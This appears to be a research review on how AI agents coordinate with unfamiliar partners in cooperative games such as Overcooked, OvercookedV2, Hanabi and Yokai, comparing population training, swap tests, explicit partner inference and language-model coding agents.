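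This takes far less data than imitating whole games. The main factor in Loftin and colleagues' bound on the number of recordings is N^(2(m + 1)), where N is the number of actions and m is the number of rounds to imitate. With two actions, this is 256 for 3 rounds and over 4 trillion for 20. The result is a theoretical reason to collect recordings of people playing with people, even when the agent does not need to copy them for the whole game.

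Researchers can also include adaptive partners in the training population. Training only with fixed partners teaches a cooperator to follow them. Sriraman and colleagues therefore add partners that can each switch between some but not all of the conventions. The cooperator then gains by trying a better convention to see whether its partner will switch to it, and by giving way if the partner doesn't. The table gives normalised scores in two games where some conventions earn more than others. In the matching game, both players try to choose the same action for 20 turns. In Task-Relay, they build an object together and can choose between several ways of making it.

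| Game and test partners | Fictitious Co-Play | ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|
| Matching game, fixed partners | 37.4 | 36.6 |
| Matching game, adaptive partners | 24.0 | 52.6 |
| Task-Relay, fixed partners | 38.9 | 44.7 |
| Task-Relay, adaptive partners | 14.5 | 53.7 |

The agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play did worst with the partners that were most able to adapt. In Task-Relay, Sriraman and colleagues found that two agents could get stuck, each waiting for the other to commit to a plan, though the Fictitious Co-Play scores there varied widely between runs. In the matching game, when the partner was fixed on the least valuable convention, the ConventionPlay agent kept testing alternatives for three to six turns, while most of the other agents adopted the partner's convention within three. The tests involved no people, and the adaptive partners resembled those in ConventionPlay's training.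 However, ConventionPlay also did better with hand-written adaptive partners.

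## Do population-trained agents model their partners? Swap tests and explicit inference

Hedayatian and colleagues changed the partner in the middle of a game to test whether a cooperator keeps track of who it is playing with, which its score with new partners does not show. A cooperator that has learned something about its first partner will be wrong about the second, so its reward should fall, while a static generalist should lose little or nothing.

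### The swap test

The test uses a cooperator with memory and the frozen partners it trained with. The cooperator plays some games entirely with partner i, and others in which partner j replaces partner i at half-time. If R(i, i) and R(i, j) are the average rewards in these games, the swap costs

Δ(i, j) = R(i, i) − R(i, j).

The swap effect is the average of this cost over all pairs of partners.

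Suppose a cooperator in the corridor meets the same partner 20 times. It earns 1 point each time they pass, and it must step before it sees which way the partner is going. Half the partners always keep right and half always keep left, and each swap replaces the partner with one of the other kind.

| Cooperator | Same partner throughout | Partner changes halfway | Swap effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps right | 10 | 10 | 0 |
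| Goes by the partner's last move | 19.5 | 18.5 | 1 |
| Decides after the first meeting and never changes its mind | 19.5 | 9.5 | 10 |

The first cooperator loses 10 points when someone who keeps left replaces someone who keeps right, and gains 10 when the swap is reversed. The test averages over all pairs so that these changes cancel out. The other two cooperators both remember their partner and do equally well if the partner stays, but the stubborn one loses ten times as many points after a swap. A large swap effect is therefore a sign that the cooperator relies on what it remembers, but a small one may mean that it ignores its partner or adjusts quickly.

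### Five populations compared

Hedayatian and colleagues ran the test on cooperators trained with five populations. Four came from earlier methods. The fifth came from quality diversity, a type of search that keeps the best solution it finds of each kind. The search sorted teams of chefs into a grid of 1,000 cells by how often they picked up onions, picked up plates and put ingredients in the pot, and kept the highest-scoring team in each cell.

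The table gives averages over six kitchens. "Variety of jobs" measures how much the partners differ in how often they do each job, and "variety of skill" measures how much their scores differ. The last column gives the cooperator's normalised score with held-out partners from the ZSC-Eval benchmark.

| Training population | Variety of jobs | Variety of skill | Swap effect | Score with held-out partners |
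|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-utility Self-Play | 8.61 | 14.32 | 32.81 | 0.51 |
| Maximum entropy | 6.65 | 16.97 | 9.82 | 0.47 |
| Trajectory Diversity | 7.24 | 16.24 | 6.59 | 0.46 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 7.46 | 16.36 | 11.84 | 0.38 |
| Quality diversity | 10.34 | 4.77 | −8.55 | 0.24 |

The quality-diversity population had the greatest variety of jobs, but its cooperator did worst with held-out partners and was the only one with a negative swap effect. Across the five populations, the held-out score had a rank correlation of 0.7 with the swap effect, 0.3 with variety of skill and −0.4 with variety of jobs. Hedayatian and colleagues conclude that a population helps more if it leads the cooperator to model its partners than if it is merely diverse. They suggest rewarding partner modelling directly during training.

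Five populations are too few to establish this. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation of 0.7 or more would still occur about 12% of the time (in 14 of the 120 possible orderings). The result also depends heavily on the quality-diversity population. Without it, the correlation for the swap effect falls to 0.4, and the correlation for variety of jobs changes from −0.4 to 0.2.

All members of that population also started from one trained agent, and the search changed only the last layer of their networks. They varied much less in skill than the other partners, which included checkpoints from different stages of training. Such variation had mattered a great deal in Strouse and colleagues' tests. The quality-diversity cooperator may therefore have done badly because it had too little practice with weak partners, not because of the variety of jobs.

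### What else a swap disturbs

A swap makes the cooperator's memory less accurate, but it also puts the new partner in a kitchen that someone else has been using. Suppose the first partner is carrying an onion at half-time and its replacement is a Hidden-utility partner that learned never to touch onions. The replacement may never have held one in training and may not know what to do with it. The reward would then fall even if the cooperator did everything right.

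The partners have no memory, so a swap cannot leave them with false expectations about the cooperator. But they are neural networks and can still behave badly in unfamiliar situations. This problem should be worst when partners have very different habits, as in the Hidden-utility population, which had by far the largest swap effect.

The state of the kitchen can also make a swap helpful. If the first partner has filled every pot and does not serve soup, a replacement that does will earn more in the second half than the first partner would have. A swap may also break a deadlock between two chefs who are blocking each other's way. Something like this may explain why the quality-diversity cooperator gained from swaps. If nothing else mattered, a cooperator that ignored its partner should have a swap effect near zero, so this cooperator's negative swap effect suggests that the test measures something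 besides partner modelling, or that it is noisy.

The swap effect is also measured in units of reward, so a cooperator that earns more with its training partners can lose more in the test. This alone could produce some correlation between the swap effect and the score with new partners. And the partners in the swap test come from the training population, so a cooperator could recognise all of them and still respond poorly to a new one.

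A cleaner experiment would change the cooperator's memory and keep the partner and kitchen the same. Mon-Williams and colleagues propose a similar experiment for future work, in which an agent starts a game with its memory from the end of an earlier one, to see whether this helps it with the same partner. Giving it the memory of a game with a different partner would test whether the wrong information does harm. Running the ordinary swap test on a cooperator without memory would also show how much a change of partner by itself reduces reward.

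### When a partner model appears

Mon-Williams and colleagues looked for partner models inside the agent's memory. They built an Overcooked task where such a model would clearly be useful. The partner could put ingredients in the pot or serve soup, and might be quick at one job and slow at the other. The agent had an extra action that told the partner which job to do, so it could earn more reward by finding out which job its partner did faster.

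The agent was an ordinary network with memory, trained only to earn reward. With new partners, it scored higher than both a network without memory and one trained with a single partner. It also tended to give each partner the job that partner did faster.

The researchers then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a partner's speed from the numbers in the agent's memory. At the start of a game the probes did no better than chance, but their accuracy rose as the agent saw more of its partner. They were much less accurate for an agent that had trained with varied partners but could not choose those partners' jobs. Their accuracy for that agent was even lower than for an agent that had trained with only one partner.

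That last comparison shows why probes need careful interpretation. An agent that trained with one partner had no reason to learn to tell partners apart, yet its memory still contained some information about their speed. This may be a by-product of remembering what happened in the game, since games go differently with fast and slow partners. The main agent's sensible job assignments are better evidence that it used its information.

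Mon-Williams and colleagues also ran a swap test, but looked at whether performance recovered after the swap rather than whether it fell. They first trained an agent in games where the partner's abilities sometimes changed partway through. In the test, the partner started out fast at preparing ingredients and slow at serving, and these abilities switched after 300 of the 600 steps. Soup production dropped and then rose again, and the agent moved the partner from preparing ingredients to serving. The agent's new instructions suited the partner's new strengths, so the kitchen is a less likely explanation for the change in behaviour in this test.

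The main agent's own speed also mattered. It could act only at intervals, and when the researchers let it act more often, it needed its partner less and settled on a policy that did not take the partner's abilities into account. A static generalist can arise this way because an agent that can do most of the work itself gains little extra reward from learning about its partner. The same may be true of many cooperators in the standard kitchens, since they cannot give orders and can often see what needs doing.

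In another experiment, the agent could not see its partner and received only its own position, the direction it faced and what it was holding. After training with partners of varied ability, it made 9.43 soups per game with new partners, compared with 5.8 for an agent trained with one partner and 1.08 for a network without memory. A blind agent also needs memory to navigate and keep track of its own work, so partner modelling does not explain the whole gap between 9.43 and 1.08. The gap between 9.43 and 5.8 is more relevant, though training with varied partners could also help in other ways.

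These experiments show that an agent can develop a partner model without a special component for it. They do not show how often this happens, because the researchers trained each kind of agent five times in each kitchen and tested only the run with the highest reward. The partners differed only in speed or in how randomly they acted, with no conflicting conventions, and no people took part.

### Partners that specialise

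Whether an agent has a reason to remember its partner also depends on how consistently the partner behaves. In *Diversity Is Not All You Need* (2024), Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, who had earlier run the lever experiment, argue that training partners should be specialists. They tested this in a version of Overcooked with several recipes, where they could classify each game by the dish the pair completed.

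A population's diversity here means the entropy of the recipes made by all its members taken together. Specialisation is minus the average entropy of each member's own recipes, so it reaches its maximum of 0 when each member makes only one recipe.

| Population | Diversity | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| Each partner always makes a different dish | 1.39 | 0 |
| Every partner picks a dish at random | 1.39 | −1.39 |

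Both populations are as diverse as possible, but knowing the partner helps to predict the dish only in the first. The sum of the two measures is the mutual information between the partner and the dish, which is 1.39 in the first population and 0 in the second.

Charakorn and colleagues found that cooperators were less robust when their training partners were less specialised. This is likely because a partner willing to make anything lets the cooperator stick to one recipe. A specialist will not switch to that recipe, so the cooperator has to learn several and find out which one its partner is making.

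Partners trained to score badly with one another are diverse and specialised, but they may work only with the teammate they trained with. Charakorn and colleagues call this overfitness, and measure it by how often a partner fails with an ideal cooperator that can make every recipe. CoMeDi's mixed-play reduces overfitness but may make the partners less specialised. Charakorn and colleagues instead train new partners to earn reward with the original ones. The new partners learn to get the originals to cooperate, and then replace them in the population. In one version, the new partners also imitate the originals directly, which preserves more of the diversity. Cooperators trained with the new partners were more robust than those trained with the originals.

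Training populations can also vary in how predictable the partners are. *Diversifying Training Pool Predictability for Zero-shot Coordination* (2024) warns that a cooperator may form rigid habits if all its partners are predictable, and may learn to work alone if they are all random. Its method trains an observer network to predict the actions and intentions of possible partners, and selects a mixture of predictable and unpredictable ones. Cooperators trained with this mixture did better with new partners in Overcooked than those trained by other diversity methods. Here a partner model helps choose the population, whether or not the trained cooperator contains one.

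### Choosing among specialist responses

Researchers can build in a partner model instead of hoping that one will develop. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues do this in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, which also contains the signalling game. They replace the single cooperator with several specialists and a system that chooses among them.

They start with a pool of ten pairs of agents, each trained by self-play with different random rewards for events in the kitchen. To measure how similar pairs A and B are, they exchange partners between the pairs and calculate

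s(A, B) = [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)] / [J(A₁, A₂) + J(B₁, B₂)],

where A₁ and A₂ are the two members of pair A. If both pairs score 200 in self-play and the mixed pairs score 180 and 160, the similarity is 340/400 = 0.85. If the mixed pairs score 20 and 40, it is 0.15.

A clustering algorithm then groups the pairs that play well together, so compatible partners should end up in the same group even if they take different routes. The algorithm also chooses the number of groups. In one kitchen, it sorted the ten pairs into three groups. The researchers then train one specialist for each group to play with its members.

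During a game, the system identifies which group a new partner most resembles. It uses networks that predict which of 44 possible intentions the partner has, such as picking up an onion from the pile or delivering a dish. One network is trained on all the partners, and each group has its own network trained only on its members. The system adds up the differences between the general network's predictions and those of each group's network, and uses the specialist for the group with the smallest total. At the start of the game it has no evidence, so it picks a specialist at random.

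Ni and colleagues compared this selection method with a single best response trained on the whole pool, using seven kitchens and ten held-out partners. The selection method matched or beat the single best response in six of the seven kitchens when the agents could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when they could see only part of it.

The score fell when the researchers omitted the grouping, and also when they kept the specialists but removed the system for choosing among them. Setting the number of groups by hand to anything from two to five made little difference. Replacing the 44 intentions with broader categories or with the six basic actions also made little difference, though the detailed intentions worked best.

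In a test with 25 held-out partners in Counter Circuit, both methods did better with larger pools, but the selection method gained more. The selection method also has several networks where the other has one, and each specialist has fewer partners to learn about, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of inferring the partner's intentions from the benefit of dividing up the training.

Ni and colleagues also compared their method with CBPR, an existing method that uses Bayes' rule to choose among specialists. They recorded how often each method took the same action as the agent that had trained with the test partner. CBPR matched that agent more often than their own method did, but earned less on average. More frequent matches therefore do not guarantee a higher score, presumably because some choices matter much more than others.

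All the test partners were agents trained separately from the training pool but with the same kind of random rewards. This similarity favours a method that sorts new partners into known groups. People may not fit any of the groups, and they may also change strategy during a game.

### Following a partner who changes

Several other methods also act on an estimate of the partner, but they estimate different things. PECAN (Lou et al., 2023) estimates the partner's approximate skill. According to Ni and colleagues, it does this from previous games with the same partner, so it needs to play some games with a partner before it can adapt to them. Skill is also a narrow description, since two equally skilled partners may go round the kitchen in opposite directions.

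*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes TALENTS, a method that estimates the partner's strategy within a single game and allows for that strategy to change. Like GAMMA, it trains a variational autoencoder on recorded games between agents and uses the decoder to generate practice partners. It then groups the codes for different styles into clusters. During training, the cooperator is given its partner's cluster and learns which actions to make more or less likely for each cluster.

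The cooperator doesn't know which cluster a new partner belongs to, so it gives each cluster a weight. At each step, the decoder predicts what a partner from each cluster would do. Clusters whose predictions fit the partner's actual action well gain weight, and the cooperator responds to the cluster with the most weight. Before the next step, the algorithm, known as fixed share, redistributes a small fraction of the total weight equally among all the clusters.

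That last step lets the cooperator adapt quickly when its partner changes strategy. Suppose there are two clusters, and each action is twice as likely under the right cluster as under the wrong one. After 20 actions from a partner in the first cluster, ordinary Bayesian updating favours that cluster by about a million to one. If the partner then switches to the second cluster's strategy, the second cluster takes the lead only after 21 more actions. If the algorithm shares out 10% of the weight at every step, the first cluster's weight never rises much above 90%, and the second cluster takes the lead three actions after the switch.

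Li and colleagues tested this by replacing the partner halfway through games, much as Hedayatian and colleagues did. Without the sharing step, TALENTS kept playing as if the original partner were still there, and its score dropped more in the second half than it did with sharing. Both versions model their partner explicitly, so the result confirms that a smaller loss after a swap can mean a better partner model.

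*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), a longer account of TALENTS, compares it with a single best response trained on each of three populations. The kitchens were harder than the standard ones, with two recipes, three cooking stations and orders that expired. Each table cell lists the TALENTS score first and the single best response's score second, both averaged over 12 held-out partners.

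| Training population | Open | Hallway | Ring | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 710 / 427 | 636 / 366 | 596 / 289 | 34 / 56 |
| Maximum entropy | 721 / 437 | 641 / 440 | 568 / 336 | 37 / 50 |
| Partners with different preferences | 842 / 470 | 643 / 454 | 648 / 640 | 57 / 79 |

TALENTS did better in three kitchens, but in Ring its lead almost disappeared when the training partners had different preferences. The test partners were trained in the same way, so the single best response may have needed little inference after practising with similar partners. In Li and colleagues' shorter paper, which used differently sized populations, the single best response averaged only 90 in Ring. The benefit of explicit inference evidently depends a good deal on how strong the single best response is.

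In Forced Coordination, the single best response won with every population. This kitchen divides the jobs between the chefs, so there is less to find out about a partner's strategy. The researchers suggest that TALENTS also lost because it practised with many ineffective partners. A cooperator in this kitchen gets almost no reward when its partner doesn't do its share, so TALENTS had little to learn from. Its practice schedule made this worse by favouring the partners it did badly with.

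The fixed-share algorithm also has a mathematical guarantee. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* interprets this to mean that, with an entirely new kind of partner, the cooperator should do no worse than if it used the response to the most similar strategy it knows. But the algorithm's losses measure how well each cluster predicts the partner's actions rather than how well the cooperator performs. The response to the most similar strategy may also be a bad one, as it was for Bob in the signalling game when Alice used an unfamiliar code.

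An estimate of the partner's strategy is also useful only in the task where the agent learned to respond to it. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* proposes estimating what the partner can do instead, which could carry over to a different task. Its method also does not need recordings of every possible partner or a population prepared in advance.

### Explicit inference with people

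Li and colleagues recruited 119 people to play three four-minute games in one of three kitchens: Hallway, Open or Forced Coordination. Everyone played one game each with TALENTS, GAMMA and a single best response to a population. The researchers slowed the agents to about human speed. TALENTS scored significantly higher than both others (p < .05), and people rated it significantly higher than the single best response for trust and how fluently the team worked.

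The analysis treats each participant's games as related, which makes its statistics more reliable than those of the GAMMA and GOAT studies. Judging by the degrees of freedom, the scores seem to come from about 86 people and the ratings from about 64, after the researchers excluded inactive players and people who failed attention checks.

This is some of the best evidence that explicit inference helps agents cooperate with people, but it does not isolate the effect of inference, because TALENTS also trained differently from the agents it was compared with. Unlike the single best response, it practised with generated partners. GAMMA did too, but TALENTS drew its partners from clusters and practised more with the difficult ones. A better comparison would be a version of TALENTS that had the same training but ignored the partner's actions during the game, which the study did not include.

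*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) extends the approach to games in which each player sees only the area nearby. Its agent, PIP, represents the partner's style and also estimates the partner's current state when the partner is out of sight. Estimating state is a different sort of inference, because an agent may know exactly how its partner plays without knowing where the partner is or what it is carrying. PIP had the highest average score in three environments, including a version of Overcooked with restricted views, and a human evaluation also supported the design.

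BEACON, described in Mirakhor's *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), applies specialists to Hanabi, where much depends on what a hint means to the other player. It sorts recorded games by convention and trains a specialist for each. During play, it uses its beliefs to simulate how the game would continue under different choices, and adapts accordingly. It achieved the best results with unfamiliar agents in two- and three-player games, using as little as a fifth of the training needed by strong methods that learn without recordings. With people, it did about as well as one of the leading methods of that kind, so its advantage there was needing less training.

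## Tasks in which partners must agree during play: OvercookedV2, Hanabi and coding agents

In the standard Overcooked kitchens, a chef can usually see what needs doing, so an agent can do well without learning much about its partner. OvercookedV2, a harder 2025 version, prevents this by giving one chef information that the other needs. Population-trained agents score poorly in cross-play on this version. Policies that language models write as code do much better, and some of them contain explicit models of the partner.

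### Kitchens with a hidden recipe

OvercookedV2 has several ingredients and recipes. The game picks a recipe at random and can pick another after each delivery. Delivering the right dish earns 20 points, and delivering a wrong one loses 20. An indicator in the kitchen displays the recipe, but each chef sees only the nearby tiles, and often only one chef can see the indicator. The chefs can also start in random positions.

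Without the randomness, the agents' limited view would not matter, because they could learn a fixed sequence of moves and carry it out without looking at anything.

A chef who knows the recipe can signal it by putting an object on a certain counter or standing in a certain place, but these signals mean nothing until both chefs interpret them in the same way. Some kitchens also have a button that displays the recipe to the other chef for a cost of 5 points. This is grounded communication, because the message is true and clear whatever the chefs have agreed. *OvercookedV2* introduces three kinds of kitchen, each in two layouts:

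- **Grounded Coordination** has the button. Agents that train together can save the 5 points by inventing a code, which then fails with strangers.
- **Demo Cook** has no button. The informed chef can put the first ingredient in the pot, and the other has to recognise this as a demonstration of what to cook.
- **Test-Time Protocol Formation** has no button either, but the chefs find out whether each delivery was correct. They can use this feedback to develop a code during the game.

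A simplified version of the last kind shows why a fixed code fails with strangers. There are two recipes, and the informed chef signals which one to cook by standing on the left or the right. Half of all strangers use left for the first recipe, and half use it for the second. A cook that always reads the signal the same way gets every dish right with half of its partners and every dish wrong with the rest, so it averages 0 points. A cook that learns from feedback has to guess only the first dish, so it averages 180 points over ten dishes.

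Learning can still fail when both chefs adapt. If the informed chef reverses its code after a mistake and the cook also reverses its reading, the next dish will be wrong too. Exactly one of them has to change. If each changes with probability one half after every mistake, a pair that starts mismatched will make two wrong dishes on average before it agrees.

### Scores of population-trained agents

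The table gives average cross-play scores between ten training runs of each method. The last column gives the Fictitious Co-Play agents' scores when paired with copies of themselves.

| Layout | Self-play | State augmentation | Other-play | Fictitious Co-Play | Fictitious Co-Play, own copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 | 22 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 | 45 |
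| Grounded Coordination Simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 | 64 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 | 86 |
| Test-Time Simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 | 35 |
| Test-Time Wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 | 95 |

Starting games from other agents' states closed much of the gap in the original kitchens, but in OvercookedV2 it helped much only in Demo Cook Simple. Fictitious Co-Play had the best cross-play score in the four layouts where the other methods did worst, but even its score of 46 is only about two correct dishes per game. It did worse than all the other methods in Demo Cook.

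This may be weak evidence about how Fictitious Co-Play performs with people. Its agents learn to follow frozen partners whose conventions never change. Cross-play pairs two of these followers, so neither may have a stable convention for the other to learn. Strouse and colleagues had not tested one Fictitious Co-Play agent with another. The OvercookedV2 paper acknowledges that a Fictitious Co-Play agent may find even a copy of itself unfamiliar, and that the training population was small.

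The scores with copies support this concern. In Demo Cook Simple, a Fictitious Co-Play agent scored 22 with a copy of itself, while a self-play agent scored 172. A copy has the same habits, so unfamiliar conventions cannot explain the low score. In Grounded Coordination Ring, however, the score fell from 86 with a copy to 6 with agents from other training runs, so those agents do seem to have had incompatible habits.

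The method has a better chance when its partners are frozen. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* tests agents with 12 held-out partners in kitchens with a restricted view. Fictitious Co-Play averaged 142 in one kitchen and 48 in another, compared with 249 and 126 for PIP, which estimates where its partner is and what the partner will do. These scores cannot be compared with those in the table because the kitchens differ, but they show that the method can be useful when the view is limited.

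Some of the low scores also come from how the agents saw the kitchen. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) centred each agent's view on the agent itself instead of using a map of the whole kitchen. This raised other-play's cross-play score in Demo Cook Simple from 47 to 117. They found that the whole-kitchen map had let agents develop extra conventions tied to fixed positions. Fictitious Co-Play might also have improved with the centred view, but they did not retrain it that way.

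### Removing conventions is not enough

Other-play and off-belief learning try to stop private conventions from forming. Other-play can shuffle recipe ingredients just as it shuffled the levers in the lever game, but researchers must first list which parts are interchangeable. Off-belief learning trains an agent to interpret its partner's past actions as if a simple reference policy, such as random play, had chosen them. If a random player turns on a light, its partner learns nothing about what the player knows, so the light cannot become a code.

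A game called Cat & Dog shows where this is the right approach. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can turn a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. Removing the wall therefore guarantees a total of 5. If Bob interprets the light correctly with probability p, signalling with it earns 10p − 10(1 − p) on average, which is more than 5 only if p is above 0.75. For strangers with no shared code, p is 0.5, so Alice should remove the wall.

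When a game offers no safe option, partners must find something to agree on. Benintendi and colleagues built a game in which two players see five cards and must privately choose the same one. Before choosing, they can point at cards for seven turns. Other-play prevents habits such as "always pick the red card", but its agents matched only as often as chance, even with copies of themselves. The researchers then let each agent see which parts of the image its partner's network was attending to, and trained it to focus on the objects its partner would look at. With this change, agents from separate training runs matched 82% of the time. The method depends on a signal from inside the partner's network, which a person could not supply directly, and the researchers tested it only with AI partners.

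Off-belief learning has a related weakness in the Test-Time kitchens. Even if a partner has used the same signal correctly five times, an agent trained this way cannot build on that, because it treats past actions as random. OvercookedV2 predicts that the method will do well in the kitchens with a button and badly in the Test-Time kitchens.

### Language models that guess at conventions

People often solve such problems with knowledge that strangers share, and language models have learned from a lot of human writing. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this is enough, using nine small games including Cat & Dog. Some models chose each action after reading a description of the game, while others wrote a complete policy as code in one attempt. The main models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, were older than those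 in the later study of coding agents.

In Cat & Dog, the models that chose actions directly scored well below the 5 points available from playing safe in cross-play. Gemini 3 Pro recognised that any code was arbitrary, but still chose "on" for the cat because "on" usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2 decided that a light would naturally warn of a dog. Each reason sounds sensible, but the two codes conflict, so the models lose 10 points when paired.

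Models that wrote code often relied on alphabetical order, which has the same problem. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but *Katze* comes after *Hund* in German. Models also did not always predict their own habits correctly. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time, but only about 5% of the time when told that Bob was an identical copy. It evidently acted as if the same code would seem natural to the copy, but coordination got worse.

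More capable models did not reliably do better. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually chose the safe option, while several larger ones did not. When Hayler and colleagues gave every model the same short written principles for avoiding any signal that an equivalent one could replace, the models consistently removed the wall. But in games where partners had time to form a convention, the same principles made the models stay with the safe option, much as off-belief learning would.

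### Coding agents and their scores

Later models did far better when they could test and revise their code. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave each coding agent up to two hours to write a policy for a game. Coding agents are language models with tools for editing files and running programs. They received the rules but no strategies, and had no access to the internet or the game's source code. The finished policy could store what had happened in a game but could not call the language model.

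The agent could run its policy only with itself or with other programs it wrote. It was told that the policy would later play with independently written partners, and that the highest self-play score might not be the best guide. Chirra and colleagues ran each model six times, with a new workspace and a differently worded prompt for each run, and played 1,024 games for every pairing of policies. They also added two population methods to the comparison. The table gives the average scores between runs.

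| Layout | Maximum entropy | GAMMA | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 1 | 4 | 85 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 11 | 4 | 110 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 4 | 7 | 82 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 83 | 17 | 105 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-Time Simple | 4 | 7 | 8 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-Time Wide | 10 | 10 | 4 | 177 | 218 |

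Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra beat every earlier method in all six layouts. Fable's policies lost little of their score when they were paired with policies from other runs. The largest drop was from 158 to 130, in Grounded Coordination Ring. Policies written by different models also worked together. The weaker GPT-5.6 Luna beat the population methods in the first four layouts but failed in the Test-Time kitchens.

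The comparison favours the coding agents in one respect, because they started with general knowledge and a written explanation of the test, whereas the other methods learned from scratch and could not read instructions. When Chirra and colleagues instead asked the same models to maximise their self-play score, the more capable ones scored higher with copies of themselves but had a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. A strong model can therefore produce the usual private conventions if it is asked to optimise self-play.

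Revising the policy also helped. In tests with three models and ten games or layouts, the agent's final policy beat its first submission in all 30 cases, and beat a policy written in a single attempt in 25. But newer models had improved even without revision. GPT-6 Astra's single attempts beat the best reinforcement-learning method in nine of the ten games or layouts. The contrast with the earlier study therefore reflects both better models and the chance to experiment. A model's performance can also depend heavily on the setting. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2 in Hayler and colleagues' Cat & Dog game, yet its revised policies scored between 129 and 202 across the six OvercookedV2 layouts.

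### Partner models in the code

The policies are readable programs, so researchers can look for partner models in the code instead of inferring them from a swap test or a probe. The excerpts that Chirra and colleagues publish contain several kinds of partner model.

One cook that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote for Test-Time Wide tracks 17 possible explanations of its partner's signals. For example, the partner might indicate the recipe by where it stands, by which way it faces, or not at all. The cook gives each explanation a probability and updates it by watching how the signals change after deliveries. The signalling game calls for this kind of belief about the partner, which the policy writes out explicitly as a program. The informed chef in the same policy never changes its signalling code, so the two chefs can't both switch at once.

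In a GPT-6 Astra policy for Test-Time Simple, the informed chef models the cook. It leaves markers on counters, sees which ingredient the cook adds to the pot, and updates its belief about how the cook interprets each arrangement of markers. It then chooses the arrangement most likely to produce the right dish. Each update assigns a likelihood of 0.98 to interpretations that predict the ingredient the cook added and 0.02 to those that predict the other ingredient. Before each update, the chef replaces 15% of its current belief with its starting belief, much as TALENTS redistributes weight among its clusters.

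This lets the chef respond quickly if the cook changes its mind. Suppose two interpretations start out equally likely. Even after ten dishes that fit the first, a single dish that fits the second raises the second's probability to about 80%.

The cook in this policy can adapt too. If the informed chef changes its message after cooking has begun and keeps sending the new one, the cook concludes that it is making the wrong dish. Other policies adapt more simply. One by Claude Fable 5.1 tries a different arrangement of markers if the pot stays empty for 20 steps despite a complete signal. Another leaves a plate on a shared counter if it has food ready but has never understood its partner's signals, so that the partner, who knows the recipe, can choose the dish.

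A good policy does not always need a belief about what kind of partner it has. In Demo Cook Simple, a cook written by Claude Opus 5 manages without one. It learns the recipe from its partner's work by looking at the ingredient already in the pot, then fetches more of it. Claude Opus 5 averaged 197 between runs in that kitchen. In the excerpts, elaborate partner models appear where the rules leave the meaning of a signal open, but the researchers chose those excerpts and did not count how many policies contain such models. They also did not remove the partner models to measure how much each contributes.

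These results show that an agent can cooperate with unfamiliar partners without training against a population prepared by researchers. They do not show that varied partners are useless. In one run that the paper documents, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote its own small population of test partners, including some with different codes and some that moved at half speed. Testing with them revealed that partners with a strict reading of the counters could not understand its signal, so it added the ability to change the signal. It remained incompatible with partners that signalled by the number of markers. Like any method that recognises partners from a list, the cook with 17 explanations can fail when a partner uses a code that is not on the list.

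### Yokai and the question of memorised benchmarks

Chirra and colleagues found similar results in Yokai, a cooperative card game. *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026) adapted the game for testing agents. Players must arrange face-down cards so that all cards of the same colour form one connected group. On each turn, a player secretly looks at two cards, moves one, and reveals or places a hint card. A hint may name several colours and need not be true. Unused hints are worth points, so players do best by ending the game as soon as they are confident the groups are complete. They lose if they end it before the groups are complete.

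A player can therefore save time by making inferences from a partner's moves. If the partner looks at two cards and puts them side by side, the cards are probably the same colour. A GPT-6 Astra policy uses these guesses when it plans, but keeps them separate from colours it has seen and ends the game only on firmer evidence.

In Hanabi, some methods train agents that score almost as well with partners from other training runs as with partners from their own. Ruhdorfer and colleagues found that the same methods still left a gap in Yokai. With nine cards and perfect memory, agents from different runs averaged 4.8 when trained with other-play and 2.8 with off-belief learning, compared with 7.3 for GPT-6 Astra and 7.0 for Claude Fable 5.1. With imperfect memory, other-play scored zero, the two language models averaged 6.5 and 6.9, and pairs of people averaged 5.7 over 25 games. People did not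 play with the agents, so these scores only show how well each type of player does with others of its type.

The models may have read about these games during their original training. Chirra and colleagues checked this for OvercookedV2 by asking four models to name the six layouts, explain their difficulties and draw them. GPT-6 Astra could not name any layout and scored zero on the questions about coordination strategies. Claude Fable 5.1 named all six, but none of the models drew a layout exactly. GPT-6 Astra still played about as well as Fable, so a model evidently did not need to know the benchmark to play at that level.

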